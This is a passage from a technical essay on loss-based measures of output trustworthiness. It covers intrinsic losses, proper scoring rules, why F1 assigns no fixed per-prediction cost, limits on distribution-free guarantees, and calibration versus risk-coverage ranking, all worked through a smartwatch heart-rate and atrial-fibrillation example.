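| Expected squared error | 0.05 × 20² = 20 | 0.5 × 6² = 18 |
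| Expected cost of showing it | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Better action | Show | Withhold |
| Expected cost of the better action | 0.5 | 1 |

B is slightly more trustworthy than A under squared error, but A is clearly better under the display's loss. Both rankings follow from the same beliefs. They differ because squared error counts a 20-beat error as about eleven times as bad as a 6-beat error, while the display's loss counts them equally.

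Which reading is better also depends on the available actions. Suppose the true heart rate is 6 beats higher than B whenever B is wrong, and the watch can adjust its readings. If it added 3 to B, the error would always be 3 beats, which has zero loss, and B would become the better reading. No such adjustment helps with A, because the two possible true heart rates are 20 beats apart.

### Default losses for unknown purposes

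The maker of a denoiser may not know whether customers will use it to count heartbeats or look for disease. Some scientists also doubt that assigning a cost is appropriate. In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher wrote that, in pure research, no assessment of the cost of wrong conclusions could be "more than a pretence". Sprenger (2012), in *The Renegade Subjectivist*, quotes this remark to explain why some statisticians have looked for a loss that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

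*Intrinsic Losses* (Robert, 1996) proposes using an *intrinsic loss* when we know nothing about the decision-maker's preferences. This kind of loss depends only on the probability distributions that the estimate and the true value imply for the data, so changing the scale on which we express the two values doesn't affect it. Squared error does depend on the scale. For the belief with 60 and 90 beats per minute, the best estimate under squared error is 66. If we instead express the same belief as the time between beats, which is 1 second at 60 beats per minute and 0.67 seconds at 90, the best estimate is 0.93 seconds, or about 64 beats per minute.

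Bernardo and Juárez (2003), in *Intrinsic Estimation*, construct an intrinsic loss from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let f_a be the distribution that the measurements would have if the estimate a were true, and f_z the distribution they have under the true value z. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so they take the smaller of the two values:

δ(a, z) = min{KL(f_a, f_z), KL(f_z, f_a)}

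For a single measurement with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, their formula reduces to

δ(a, z) = (a − z)² / (2σ²)

An error of 6 beats therefore has a loss of 4.5 on a sensor with a standard deviation of 2 beats, but only 0.5 on a sensor with a standard deviation of 6. The wearer sees the same wrong number in both cases. The intrinsic loss measures how easy an error is to detect from the data, which may be only weakly related to the harm it causes.

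Sprenger gives an example of this difference. An experiment tested whether people could influence a random machine with their minds, and 50.018 per cent of more than 104 million trials came out as zeros. Under Bernardo's method, which uses an intrinsic loss, this result is incompatible with a rate of exactly one half. Sprenger considers a small bias in the machine a much more plausible explanation than psychic powers, and he questions the value of the statistical conclusion if it doesn't help settle the scientific question.

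Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *Integrated objective Bayesian estimation and hypothesis testing*, broadly support the approach but describe technical limits. The Kullback–Leibler loss has no upper bound, and it doesn't work when each distribution allows values that the other rules out. They suggest the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, as a possible alternative. They also object that the cut-off for accepting a hypothesis is not derived from a loss. A watch would have the same problem, since an intrinsic loss of 0.5 can't be compared with the inconvenience of recording again until someone decides how much loss that inconvenience equals.

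### Averaging over many users

Another default is to average over the losses that different users might face. This is easiest with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a trace is misleading. Suppose a user discards a trace when the reported probability that it is misleading is above a threshold θ. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) sets this user's loss at 2θ for discarding a faithful trace, 2(1 − θ) for using a misleading one, and zero otherwise. The wearer in the first loss table has a threshold of 0.1, because the wearer loses 1 more by discarding a faithful trace than by using it, and 9 more by using a misleading trace than by discarding it. The jogger, who put the loss from a misleading trace at 2, has a threshold of 0.5.

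Schervish studied averages of these losses in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper loss S for a reported probability x and a yes-or-no outcome y has the form

S(x, y) = ∫ S_θ(x, y) w(θ) dθ

where S_θ is the loss for a user with threshold θ and w(θ) is the weight given to such users. Equal weights produce the Brier score, which is the squared error of the reported probability. Weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) produce log loss. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends it from yes-or-no events to estimates of quantities, which would include a heart rate.

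The philosopher Levinstein uses the theorem to connect accuracy with practical value. Someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face can average the expected loss over the possible decisions, and under natural assumptions this average is a proper loss.

The choice of weights can change which forecast scores better. Log loss gives so much weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 that a single forecast of zero probability for something that then happens makes the average loss infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared two solar-flare forecasts and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency's was better than Trinity College Dublin's under the Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.193, but infinitely worse under log loss. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the value judgment behind log loss that tiny differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously.

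The weights can also be chosen to emphasise particular mistakes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that estimate their own chance of completing a task. Putting more weight on low thresholds increases the penalty for an agent that expects success and then fails, a mistake that can delay handing the task to a person.

Even sensible weights describe a population rather than the individual user. Suppose half of a watch's users are patients with the losses in the first loss table and half are joggers. Using the trace with a 0.30 probability of being misleading has a conditional risk of 3 for the patients and 0.6 for the joggers. If the watch must treat everyone the same way, using the trace has an average risk of 1.8, so the watch should withhold it, for a loss of 1. If the watch reports the probability and lets users decide, the patients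 record again, the joggers use the trace, and the average loss falls to 0.8. A maker who doesn't know its users' losses therefore has a good reason to report the probability and let them decide.

These users disagree about where to set the threshold, but they rank the traces the same way because a higher probability of being misleading is worse for all of them. Vashistha and Farahi prove a related result for decisions that depend on whether a score passes a threshold. A model that ranks cases correctly allows the highest possible utility for every cost in a broad class, even if its probabilities are wrong. In 400 simulated datasets, a miscalibrated model with the correct ranking did about as well as the true probabilities, while a calibrated model with a poor ranking did worse.

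This result assumes that users can find the best threshold for the model's scores. A patient who calculates a threshold of 0.1 from the costs still needs probabilities that are accurate around 0.1. The result also assumes that everyone means the same thing by a misleading output. The order of Readings A and B reversed because the two losses weight a 6-beat error differently, and no ranking by a single probability can fit both losses.

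Vashistha and Farahi recommend judging models by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. But AUC also contains hidden weights. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), David Hand showed that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to averaging over a particular and undesirable distribution of cost ratios.

### Whether the loss is any less arbitrary

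Even if the loss determines the uncertainty measure, a critic could object that the choice is still arbitrary, because one must now choose between squared error and log loss instead of between variance and entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the right loss can be hard to know.

Hennig and Kutlukaya support part of this objection. They argue that no formal procedure can choose the loss, because the procedure would need another loss to define a good choice. They illustrate the difficulty with a business case, which they disguise as a restaurant chain that wants to predict the turnover of new branches, though the rankings they report are real. Under squared error, ordinary least squares came second among five prediction methods, and the MM-estimator, which is less sensitive to outliers, came third. Under absolute error, the MM-estimator came first and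 least squares fourth.

The client then said that any prediction more than 10 per cent off was essentially useless. By that standard, every method gave useful predictions for fewer than a third of the 154 existing branches. After seeing this, the client raised the limit to 20 per cent, and the MM-estimator moved from fourth place to first. The example suggests that users may not start with a settled loss function that they can state. Hennig and Kutlukaya accept that people revise their judgments when they learn more, but warn that changing a loss after seeing the results can bias the analysis and should not be done lightly.

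Still, they could give reasons for and against each loss. Suppose two methods predict for the same two branches, the first with errors of 10,000 and 10 and the second with errors of 9,990 and 20. Squared error favours the second method. But if the errors represent money, both methods lose 10,010, which is an argument for absolute error. Beyond some point, the exact size of an error hardly matters, because the company would notice within months that a branch was doing badly and could change its staffing or close it. These are claims about what happens after a bad prediction, and someone who knows the business can dispute them.

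Likewise, for the heart-rate display, comparison with an electrocardiogram can show how often the error exceeds 5 beats per minute, and a study of users could show whether errors of that size change what people do and harm them as a result. Neither can establish that one such error is as bad as ten blank displays, because that is a value judgment. Researchers can ask people for that judgment or infer it from their decisions. Hennig and Kutlukaya expect that different groups of experts may legitimately reach different answers, and that there will almost never be a decisive argument for the exact shape of a loss.

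The reply to the critic therefore only partly succeeds. Specifying a loss doesn't produce a unique measure of uncertainty that everyone must accept, but it turns a choice between formulas into questions about consequences, some of which have factual answers. It can also show which disagreements matter. Hennig and Kutlukaya suggest listing the properties a loss should have and examining the results for all losses with those properties, although they consider this often impractical.

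Readings A and B are easy to rank under the same form of loss, with a fixed loss for any error above a tolerance and a loss of 1 for withholding. If the tolerance is below 6 beats, both readings can exceed it, and A is never worse than B, whatever the loss for an error. If the tolerance is at least 6 but below 20, only A can exceed it, and B is better. To rank the two readings, users need to decide whether an error of 6 beats matters, but they don't need to agree on whether the loss for a bad reading is 10 or 3.

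## Theory: why F1 gives no cost for a single prediction

Every loss so far applied to one output at a time. F1, which Bench identified as the harder case, does not define a loss for each output. The nearest substitute is a pair of costs, one for a false positive and one for a false negative, but these hold only for a given population and level of performance.

### The price of one mistake

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recordings, 100 contain atrial fibrillation. A classifier finds 80 of these cases, misses 20 and wrongly flags 20 healthy recordings, so F1 is 160/200 = 0.800. If it wrongly flags one more healthy recording, F1 falls to 160/201 = 0.796.

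Another set of 1,000 recordings has only 10 cases. The classifier finds 8, misses 2 and wrongly flags 2, so F1 is again 16/20 = 0.800. One more false positive lowers it to 16/21 = 0.762, a drop of 0.038, compared with 0.004 for the same mistake in the first set.

If F1 were an average of losses on individual recordings, the two falls would be equal, because both sets contain 1,000 recordings. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2015) calls a metric *non-decomposable* when its value for a set of examples is not a sum of values for the individual examples. *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited* (2017) also calls such metrics "set metrics".

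We can work out the price of a mistake in general. Write D for the denominator of F1, which is 2TP + FP + FN. Wrongly flagging one more healthy recording adds 1 to D and leaves the numerator alone. Missing a case that the classifier had found takes 2 from the numerator and 1 from D. Subtracting the new F1 from the old one gives

fall from one more false positive = F1 / (D + 1)

fall from one more missed case = (2 − F1) / (D − 1)

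In the set with 100 cases, these are 0.8/201 = 0.0040 and 1.2/199 = 0.0060. Both values depend on F1 and D, so they depend on how the classifier labeled all the other recordings. A wearer with one label can't work out the cost of a mistake in it without knowing the results for the rest of the set.

Because F1 leaves out correct negatives, the error rate can change a lot while F1 stays the same. If someone adds 9,000 healthy recordings to the set with 100 cases and the classifier labels them all healthy, its error rate falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but F1 stays at 0.800.

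Leaving out correct negatives also makes F1 depend on which class we call positive. If "no fibrillation" were the positive label in the original 1,000 recordings, the same predictions would have an F1 of 1,760/1,800 = 0.978. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) describes this asymmetry as a problem when both kinds of mistake are costly, and mentions that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant.

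This limitation does not apply when one instance contains a set of predictions. For example, when a model labels each pixel in an image, the image has its own F1 score.

### Two meanings of expected F1

Conditional risk is an expected loss, so a natural way to apply it to F1 is to take the expected value of F1. Researchers define this expected value in two ways, and *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) compares them.

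One definition starts from a particular finite set, such as the 30 recordings that a watch made last week. Their true labels are unknown, so we compute F1 for every possible combination of true labels and average the results under the model's belief:

E[2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)]

The other definition starts from a population. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, take the probabilities that a randomly drawn recording is a true positive, a false positive or a false negative, and put those probabilities into the formula:

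2E[TP] / (2E[TP] + E[FP] + E[FN])

Natarajan and colleagues describe the finite-set version as the average score over infinitely many test sets of a fixed size, and the population version as the score on a single infinitely large test set. Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal, in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, express the same distinction mathematically, with the finite-set version as the expectation of a function and the population version as a function of expectations.

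The expected F1 and the population F1 can differ because F1 is not a linear function of the counts. For example, suppose a classifier flags two recordings, each with an independent probability of 0.5 of containing fibrillation. The number of real cases is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the corresponding F1 is 0, 2/3 or 1. The expected F1 is 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583. On average there is one true positive and one false positive, so the population F1 is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667. The expected F1 is lower because having one case fewer than average lowers the score by 0.667, while having one more raises it by only 0.333.

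The gap narrows as the set grows. With the same probabilities and every recording flagged, the expected F1 is 0.651 for 10 recordings and 0.665 for 100. Ye and colleagues prove that the two versions converge for large sets of independent examples. They also prove that, leaving aside ties between equal probabilities, the best predictions for one version are nearly the best for the other on such sets.

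When a test set is small and positives are rare, predictions chosen to maximise the expected F1 of that set can score higher than the best fixed threshold. Ye and colleagues showed this with artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities, with 5 per cent of examples positive. On 2,000 test sets of 100 examples each, the set-specific predictions had an average F1 of 63.3 per cent, against 60.7 per cent for the threshold. On a set of 3,000 examples, the two methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

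Calculating the finite-set version directly soon becomes impossible as the set grows. A set of n recordings has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true labels, which is about a billion for the week's 30 recordings, and there are as many combinations of predictions to compare. The problem is manageable if the labels are independent, for two reasons. First, the information scientist David Lewis showed in 1995 that the best predictions always flag the k most probable recordings, for some k, which leaves only n + 1 candidates. Second, F1 depends only on counts, so the calculation needs only the probability of each possible number of cases among the flagged recordings and among the rest. Natarajan and colleagues extend this method to a broad class of metrics, with a running time that grows with the cube of n. For F1, the running time of an algorithm by Ye and colleagues grows only with the square of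 n, and it can handle tens of thousands of examples within seconds.

Recordings from the same wearer aren't independent, because a person who had fibrillation on Monday is more likely to have it on Tuesday. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives an exact method that allows for this dependence. For each recording and each number s, the method requires the probability that the recording is a case *and* that the whole set contains s cases. That is about n² probabilities instead of 2ⁿ, but a classifier that outputs a separate probability for each recording doesn't provide them. In the paper's experiments, the exact method did not always perform best, since errors in estimating so many probabilities can outweigh the benefit.

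In the finite-set version, the right label for one recording also depends on the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an instance with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its set, labelling the instance positive maximises expected F1. If the set also contains many instances with a probability of 0.5, it should be labelled negative. The instance and its probability are the same in both cases, so no loss table for this instance alone could produce both decisions.

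### Costs at the best achievable F1

The population version allows a partial escape. Let TP, FP and FN now be shares of the population, and let π be the share of recordings that contain fibrillation, so that TP = π − FN. Write F\* for the highest F1 that any available classifier achieves. By definition, every classifier satisfies

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) ≤ F\*

Multiply both sides by the denominator, replace TP with π − FN, and collect the terms:

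(2 − F\*) FN + F\* FP ≥ 2π(1 − F\*)

The right-hand side is the same for every classifier, and the two sides are equal only for a classifier that reaches F\*. Maximising F1 is therefore equivalent to minimising the left-hand side, which is a sum of losses. The loss is 2 − F\* for each missed case, F\* for each false positive and zero for each correct label. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) derives these losses for F1 and related metrics. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for any metric that is a ratio of two averages.

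Suppose that 0.8 is the best achievable F1 and that the classifier with 20 missed cases and 20 false positives reaches it. A missed case then costs 1.2 and a false positive 0.8, so the classifier's total cost is 1.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 40. A second classifier finds 90 of the 100 cases but wrongly flags 50 healthy recordings. Its total cost is 1.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 52, and its F1 is 180/240 = 0.75. The difference in cost, 12, divided by the second classifier's F1 denominator, 240, equals the difference in F1, 0.05.

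These costs apply to single recordings, so a per-instance Bayes risk follows. If p is the probability of fibrillation, flagging the recording has a conditional risk of (1 − p)F\* and leaving it alone has a conditional risk of p(2 − F\*). The two are equal when p = F\*/2. The best rule is to flag every recording whose probability is above half the best achievable F1, and the uncertainty measure is

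h(p) = min{p(2 − F\*), (1 − p)F\*}

With F\* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. The threshold can't exceed 0.5 because F1 can't exceed 1. Lipton and colleagues prove the threshold result directly and point out that it requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 40 per cent of recordings with a probability of 0.4 are cases.

The measure h can rank recordings differently from the probability of a wrong label. For recordings with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, the lowest achievable probabilities of a wrong label are 0.30 and 0.40, so the first looks safer. But with F\* = 0.8, h is 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36 for the first and 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the second, so the second looks safer. Entropy is also lower for the first, so ranking by it would put these recordings in the wrong order for someone who judges the classifier by F1.

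Minimising wrong labels can also give an F1 far below the best achievable. Suppose that each of 1,000 recordings has an independent 0.49 probability of fibrillation. Flagging none of them minimises expected errors but gives an F1 of 0, while flagging all of them gives about 0.66. This contradicts the statement by Waegeman and colleagues that the loss in F1 from minimising wrong labels instead of maximising F1 can never exceed 0.5.

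### Finding F\*

The costs depend on F\*, which nobody knows until they have found the best classifier. One way round this is to guess the costs, find the best classifier for them, and then update the costs. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain (2015) build a training method on this idea in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures* and show that it converges quickly.

For example, suppose that 100 recordings each have a 0.9 probability of being a case, another 100 each have a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 800 have a probability of zero. The expected number of cases is then 130.

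1. Start with a threshold of 0.5. The classifier flags the first group and finds 90 cases, so F1 is 180/230 = 0.783.
2. Half of that is 0.391, which becomes the new threshold. The classifier now flags the second group too and finds all 130 cases, so F1 is 260/330 = 0.788.
3. The threshold moves to 0.394. No label changes, so F\* is 0.788.

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues instead train a classifier for each of many possible costs and keep the one with the highest F1 on separate data. Approximate costs are good enough, but the guarantee weakens as positives become rarer, so a rare condition requires a finer search. Koyejo and colleagues estimate the probabilities once, then search for the best threshold, and prove that this approaches the best possible F1 as the amount of data grows. Mao and colleagues object that such a guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data and with unrestricted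 classifiers. They give a simple example in which the linear classifier with the best F1 has a quite different boundary from a standard linear classifier, so moving the threshold of a trained classifier isn't always enough.

### Why the costs are not the user's

The ratio of the cost of a missed case to the cost of a false positive is (2 − F\*)/F\*, which depends only on how well the best classifier performs. A missed case costs 1.5 times as much as a false positive at F\* = 0.8, and nine times as much at F\* = 0.2. The screening clinic considered a missed case ten times as bad as a false positive, and the F1 costs would match that judgment only if the best achievable F1 were 2/11, or about 0.18. If the clinic bought a better classifier, the F1 costs would put less weight on missed cases, although a missed case would be just as harmful to the patient.

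The mismatch is worst when the classifier is uninformative. Suppose a denoiser has destroyed all the information about rhythm, so the classifier assigns every recording a probability of 0.05, the share of cases in the population. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.1/1.05 = 0.095 and a threshold of 0.048. Every recording's probability is just above that threshold, so the best policy under F1 is to flag all 1,000 people, 950 of whom are healthy. The clinic's threshold is 1/11, so it would flag nobody. Lipton and colleagues prove that this happens with any uninformative classifier. They studied a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles and is scored by the average F1 over all labels. When the features that predict a rare label are lost, the best threshold leads the system to assign that label frequently, which they consider far from desirable.

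F\* also depends on the population. If a recording has a probability of 0.4 in both a heart clinic and a survey of healthy volunteers, its F1 costs will differ between the two, and its best label may differ too. To test how much this matters, Ye and colleagues set a threshold on balanced data, then applied it to a test set that contained only examples with a true probability below 0.5. Even with the true probabilities, the old threshold gave an F1 of only 21 per cent, while choosing the labels afresh for the new set gave 38 per cent.

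Choosing labels afresh relies more heavily on accurate probabilities than tuning a threshold does. In one of their tests with a badly fitting model, choosing labels afresh scored 68 per cent, while a threshold tuned on the training data scored 89 per cent. A tuned threshold needs only the correct ranking, as in Vashistha and Farahi's result.

### What withholding does to F1

Selective prediction changes the population by design. In the small population above, the recordings with a probability of 0.4 have the highest h, at 0.6 × 0.788 = 0.47. A system that withholds its least trustworthy outputs would therefore withhold those 100. Of the recordings that remain, 90 are cases, and flagging the first group gives an F1 of 180/190 = 0.947. The threshold rises from 0.394 to 0.474. If the system then had to label another recording with a probability of 0.4, the best label would be "no fibrillation"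 instead of "fibrillation".

The definition of F1 also doesn't specify how to count the 40 cases among the withheld recordings. Leaving them out gives the F1 of 0.947. Counting them as missed gives 180/(180 + 10 + 40) = 0.783, slightly worse than the 0.788 from delivering every label. Withholding therefore looks like a large improvement or a slight decline, depending on the convention. A user could settle this by giving "withhold" its own row in a loss table, but could then use those losses instead of F1.

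The earlier proof that a system should withhold the outputs with the highest expected loss assumed a loss on each prediction. It doesn't apply to F1, because the costs used in h are no longer correct once the system withholds any output. One can recompute F\* after each round of withholding, or test directly whether F1 rises on the remaining outputs, but h still isn't a fixed property of a single output.

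### Other metrics

Koyejo and colleagues derive the best threshold for a family of metrics, and their result shows which of these metrics share F1's problem. An asterisk marks the best achievable value of the metric.

| Metric | Flag a recording if p is above | Does the threshold depend on the best achievable score? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | π | No |
| Recall | 0 | No |
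| Precision | Precision\* | Yes |
| F1 | F\*/2 | Yes |
| Jaccard index | J\* / (1 + J\*) | Yes |

The Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1 and gives the same threshold. An F1 of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 80/120 = 0.667, and the threshold is again 0.667/1.667 = 0.4.

Precision is an average over the recordings that the classifier flags. For a single flagged recording, the natural indicator is 1 − p, the probability that the flag is wrong, which is useful to a wearer who has just received an alert. But precision assigns no cost to the recordings that the classifier does not flag. The classifier also determines how many recordings are in the average, so flagging only the recordings with the highest p maximises precision.

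Recall is an average over the actual cases. The number of cases doesn't depend on the classifier, so each missed case has a fixed cost of one divided by that number. False positives have no cost, so the threshold is 0 and the best policy is to flag everyone.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of healthy recordings that the classifier labels correctly. When the class frequencies are fixed, maximizing it is the same as minimizing a sum of losses over individual recordings. If π is the share of recordings that contain fibrillation, a missed case has a loss of 1/(2π) and a false positive has a loss of 1/(2(1 − π)). When one recording in ten contains fibrillation, these losses are 5 and 0.56, and the decision threshold is 0.1. For a recording with probability p of fibrillation, the Bayes risk is then min{5p, 0.56(1 − p)}, regardless of how good the classifier is. However,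 the nine-to-one ratio between the losses comes from the rarity of the condition, so a clinic would still need to check whether it reflects the relative harm of the two errors.

Natarajan and colleagues treat balanced accuracy as non-decomposable, while *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2018) lists it as linear. They differ because they define the target differently. In a population, π is a known constant, but in a week of recordings the number of cases is uncertain, and so is the cost of missing one. Withholding outputs can also change the class frequencies among those that remain.

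The Matthews correlation is the correlation between the predicted and true labels:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation includes correct negatives, but fixing the class frequencies doesn't make it additive, because the number of flagged recordings still appears under the square root. In the two sets of 1,000 recordings at the start of this section, one more false positive lowers it by 0.005 in the set with 100 cases and by 0.038 in the set with 10. Ramaswamy and colleagues show how to find local costs for metrics of this kind. Under mild conditions, the best classifier also minimises a sum of losses whose costs are the slopes of the metric at that classifier's own rates of correct and wrong labels. For F1, these slopes are in the ratio of 2 − F\* to F\*. For the Matthews correlation, they depend on the full set of rates, so they can't be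 calculated from a single number.

AUC has no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy recording, so its losses are defined for pairs of recordings. A healthy recording with a score of 0.6 is ranked correctly against a case with a score of 0.9 but incorrectly against a case with a score of 0.3. We could average over all the cases it might be paired with, but the result would depend on how the classifier scores other people's recordings. It would also be a loss for the recording's position in a ranking, whereas the wearer has to decide what to do about one recording.

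## How an indicator for single outputs can be tested

Any test of a trustworthiness indicator has to group instances, because each instance has only one outcome. If a wearer uses a trace with an expected loss of 0.4, the actual loss is either 0 or 10, and neither result shows that the 0.4 was wrong.

Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, observes that cross-validation gives a global error rate and that calibration pools instances with the same score. He also describes a harder case, where a model's output includes uncertainty about its own probabilities. Suppose one model puts all its weight on a 0.5 probability that a recording contains fibrillation. Another puts half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. Both give fibrillation an overall probability of 0.5, so the recording's one true label isn't evidence for either model over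 the other.

### Limits on guarantees for single inputs

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed margin of error to predictions. In a simple version, someone fits a model to half the data, measures its errors on the other half, and takes roughly the 95th percentile of those errors as the margin. At least 95 per cent of new cases will then fall within the margin, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as they come from that same distribution.

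The 95 per cent is an average over people. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95 per cent of all patients and wrong for everyone under 25. A patient would prefer a 95 per cent guarantee for people with exactly their own features. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, because any method that offered it would produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every input that isn't common enough to recur exactly. Without such assumptions, the outcome might change abruptly at this patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms, which nobody else in the data shares.

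Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that are right for 99.5 per cent of all patients. Even if all the errors fall in one such subgroup, they affect at most 5 per cent of it. But these ranges are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Restricting the subgroups in advance, for example to sets of similar patients, makes useful guarantees possible.

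The limit closest to our problem concerns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a trace is misleading. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derives a minimum average length for confidence intervals that cover this probability without relying on assumptions. If the true probability is 0.04 for every trace, a 95 per cent interval must have an average length of at least 0.4, however much data there is. If using a misleading trace has a loss of 10, an interval of length 0.4 spans four units of expected loss, while recording again has a loss of only one.

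More data doesn't help because two very different populations can look the same if no trace ever recurs. In one, every trace has a 0.04 probability of being misleading. In the other, 4 per cent of traces are certain to be misleading, the rest are certain to be faithful, and the misleading ones are scattered without any pattern.

These theorems rule out assumption-free guarantees for single inputs. An estimate for one input can still be accurate, particularly if similar inputs have similar outcomes, but no one can guarantee this from the data alone. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) also prove, in *Distribution-free binary classification*, that assumption-free calibration is possible only for scores that divide the inputs into a countable number of groups. Sorting scores into bins meets this condition, unlike fitting a smooth curve to them.

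### Calibration of cost

An indicator has calibrated costs if instances with a predicted loss of s lose s on average. Write f(s) for the average loss that these instances actually incur. Wang and Holmes measure the typical gap between the two:

E|f(s) − s|

The expectation is over the instances' scores. Under 0–1 loss, this is the expected calibration error, a standard measure for classifiers that is closely related to the Uncertainty Calibration Error. The formula works for any loss on single instances, so it doesn't require dividing outputs into correct and incorrect. For the 1,000 traces with a predicted loss of 0.4 and an actual average loss of 2, the calibration error is 1.6.

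A plot of f(s) against s is called a reliability diagram. Where f(s) is above s, the model is overconfident. (Wang and Holmes print this inequality the other way round, which would be right for a score where higher is better.)

To estimate f(s), researchers usually sort the scores into bins, and small bins produce spurious errors. Suppose a bin holds 25 traces, each with a predicted loss of 0.4 and a true 0.04 probability of being misleading. The average loss in the bin is 0 if no trace is misleading, 0.4 if one is, and 0.8 if two are. The expected absolute gap between the predicted loss and the bin's average loss is therefore 0.29, even though the indicator is perfect.

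An indicator that gives every trace the overall average loss has zero calibration error, but it can't help anyone choose between traces.

### Ranking and the risk–coverage curve

To find out whether an indicator can tell outputs apart, we can withhold those with the worst scores and see whether the average loss falls. *Coverage* is the share of outputs delivered, and *selective risk* is the average loss on the delivered outputs. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. Sort n test instances from the lowest predicted loss to the highest, and let ℓ_j be the loss incurred on the jth. The area under the curve is

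AURC = (1/n) Σ_i (1/i) Σ_{j ≤ i} ℓ_j

Here i is the number of outputs delivered, from 1 to n. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk if someone chose the coverage at random.

The five instances below show how an indicator can rank perfectly while being badly calibrated. Suppose each instance represents a large group with the same score, so the incurred loss is f(s).

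| Instance | Predicted loss | Incurred loss | Coverage if we stop here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 100% | 2.00 |

The indicator orders the five instances perfectly, and the area under the curve is 0.69. But the calibration error is 1.74, mostly because the indicator predicts a loss of 0.5 for the last instance, whose actual loss is 6. An indicator that predicted a loss of 2 for all five instances would have a calibration error of zero and, with ties broken at random, an expected area of 2.

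The property that matters depends on how people use the indicator. If a clinic has decided to deliver 60 per cent of its outputs, it only needs the predictions to be in the right order, and it gets the lowest possible selective risk, 0.33. A wearer who compares each predicted loss with the cost of recording again, which is 1, needs predictions on the right scale. All five predictions are below 1, so the wearer uses every trace and has an average loss of 2. With calibrated predictions, the wearer would record again for the last two traces, and the average loss would be 0.6.

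Replacing 0.4 with 3, 0.5 with 6, and so on repairs the scale without changing the order, so this kind of recalibration can't repair a bad order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged. Sorting scores into a few bins can make the curve worse, because the choice among tied instances becomes random. In their tests on photographs from 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that can reorder instances slightly, consistently improved calibration but hardly changed ranking quality. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most.

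The area under the curve reflects the quality of the underlying model as well as the indicator's ranking, as Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) note in *Soft Dice Confidence*. A poor indicator on an accurate model can therefore have a smaller area than a good indicator on an inaccurate one. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot compare each curve with that of an ideal indicator, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier is 80 per cent accurate, the ideal indicator accepts no errors until coverage passes 80 per cent.

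However, the ideal may be unattainable. If every prediction has the same 0.2 probability of being wrong, no indicator can separate the right ones from the wrong ones in advance. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to several sources, including this unavoidable noise, the limits of the classifier and errors in ranking. The gap also grew when the test data differed from the training data, so a curve measured at one hospital may be too optimistic for another.

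### The best possible order

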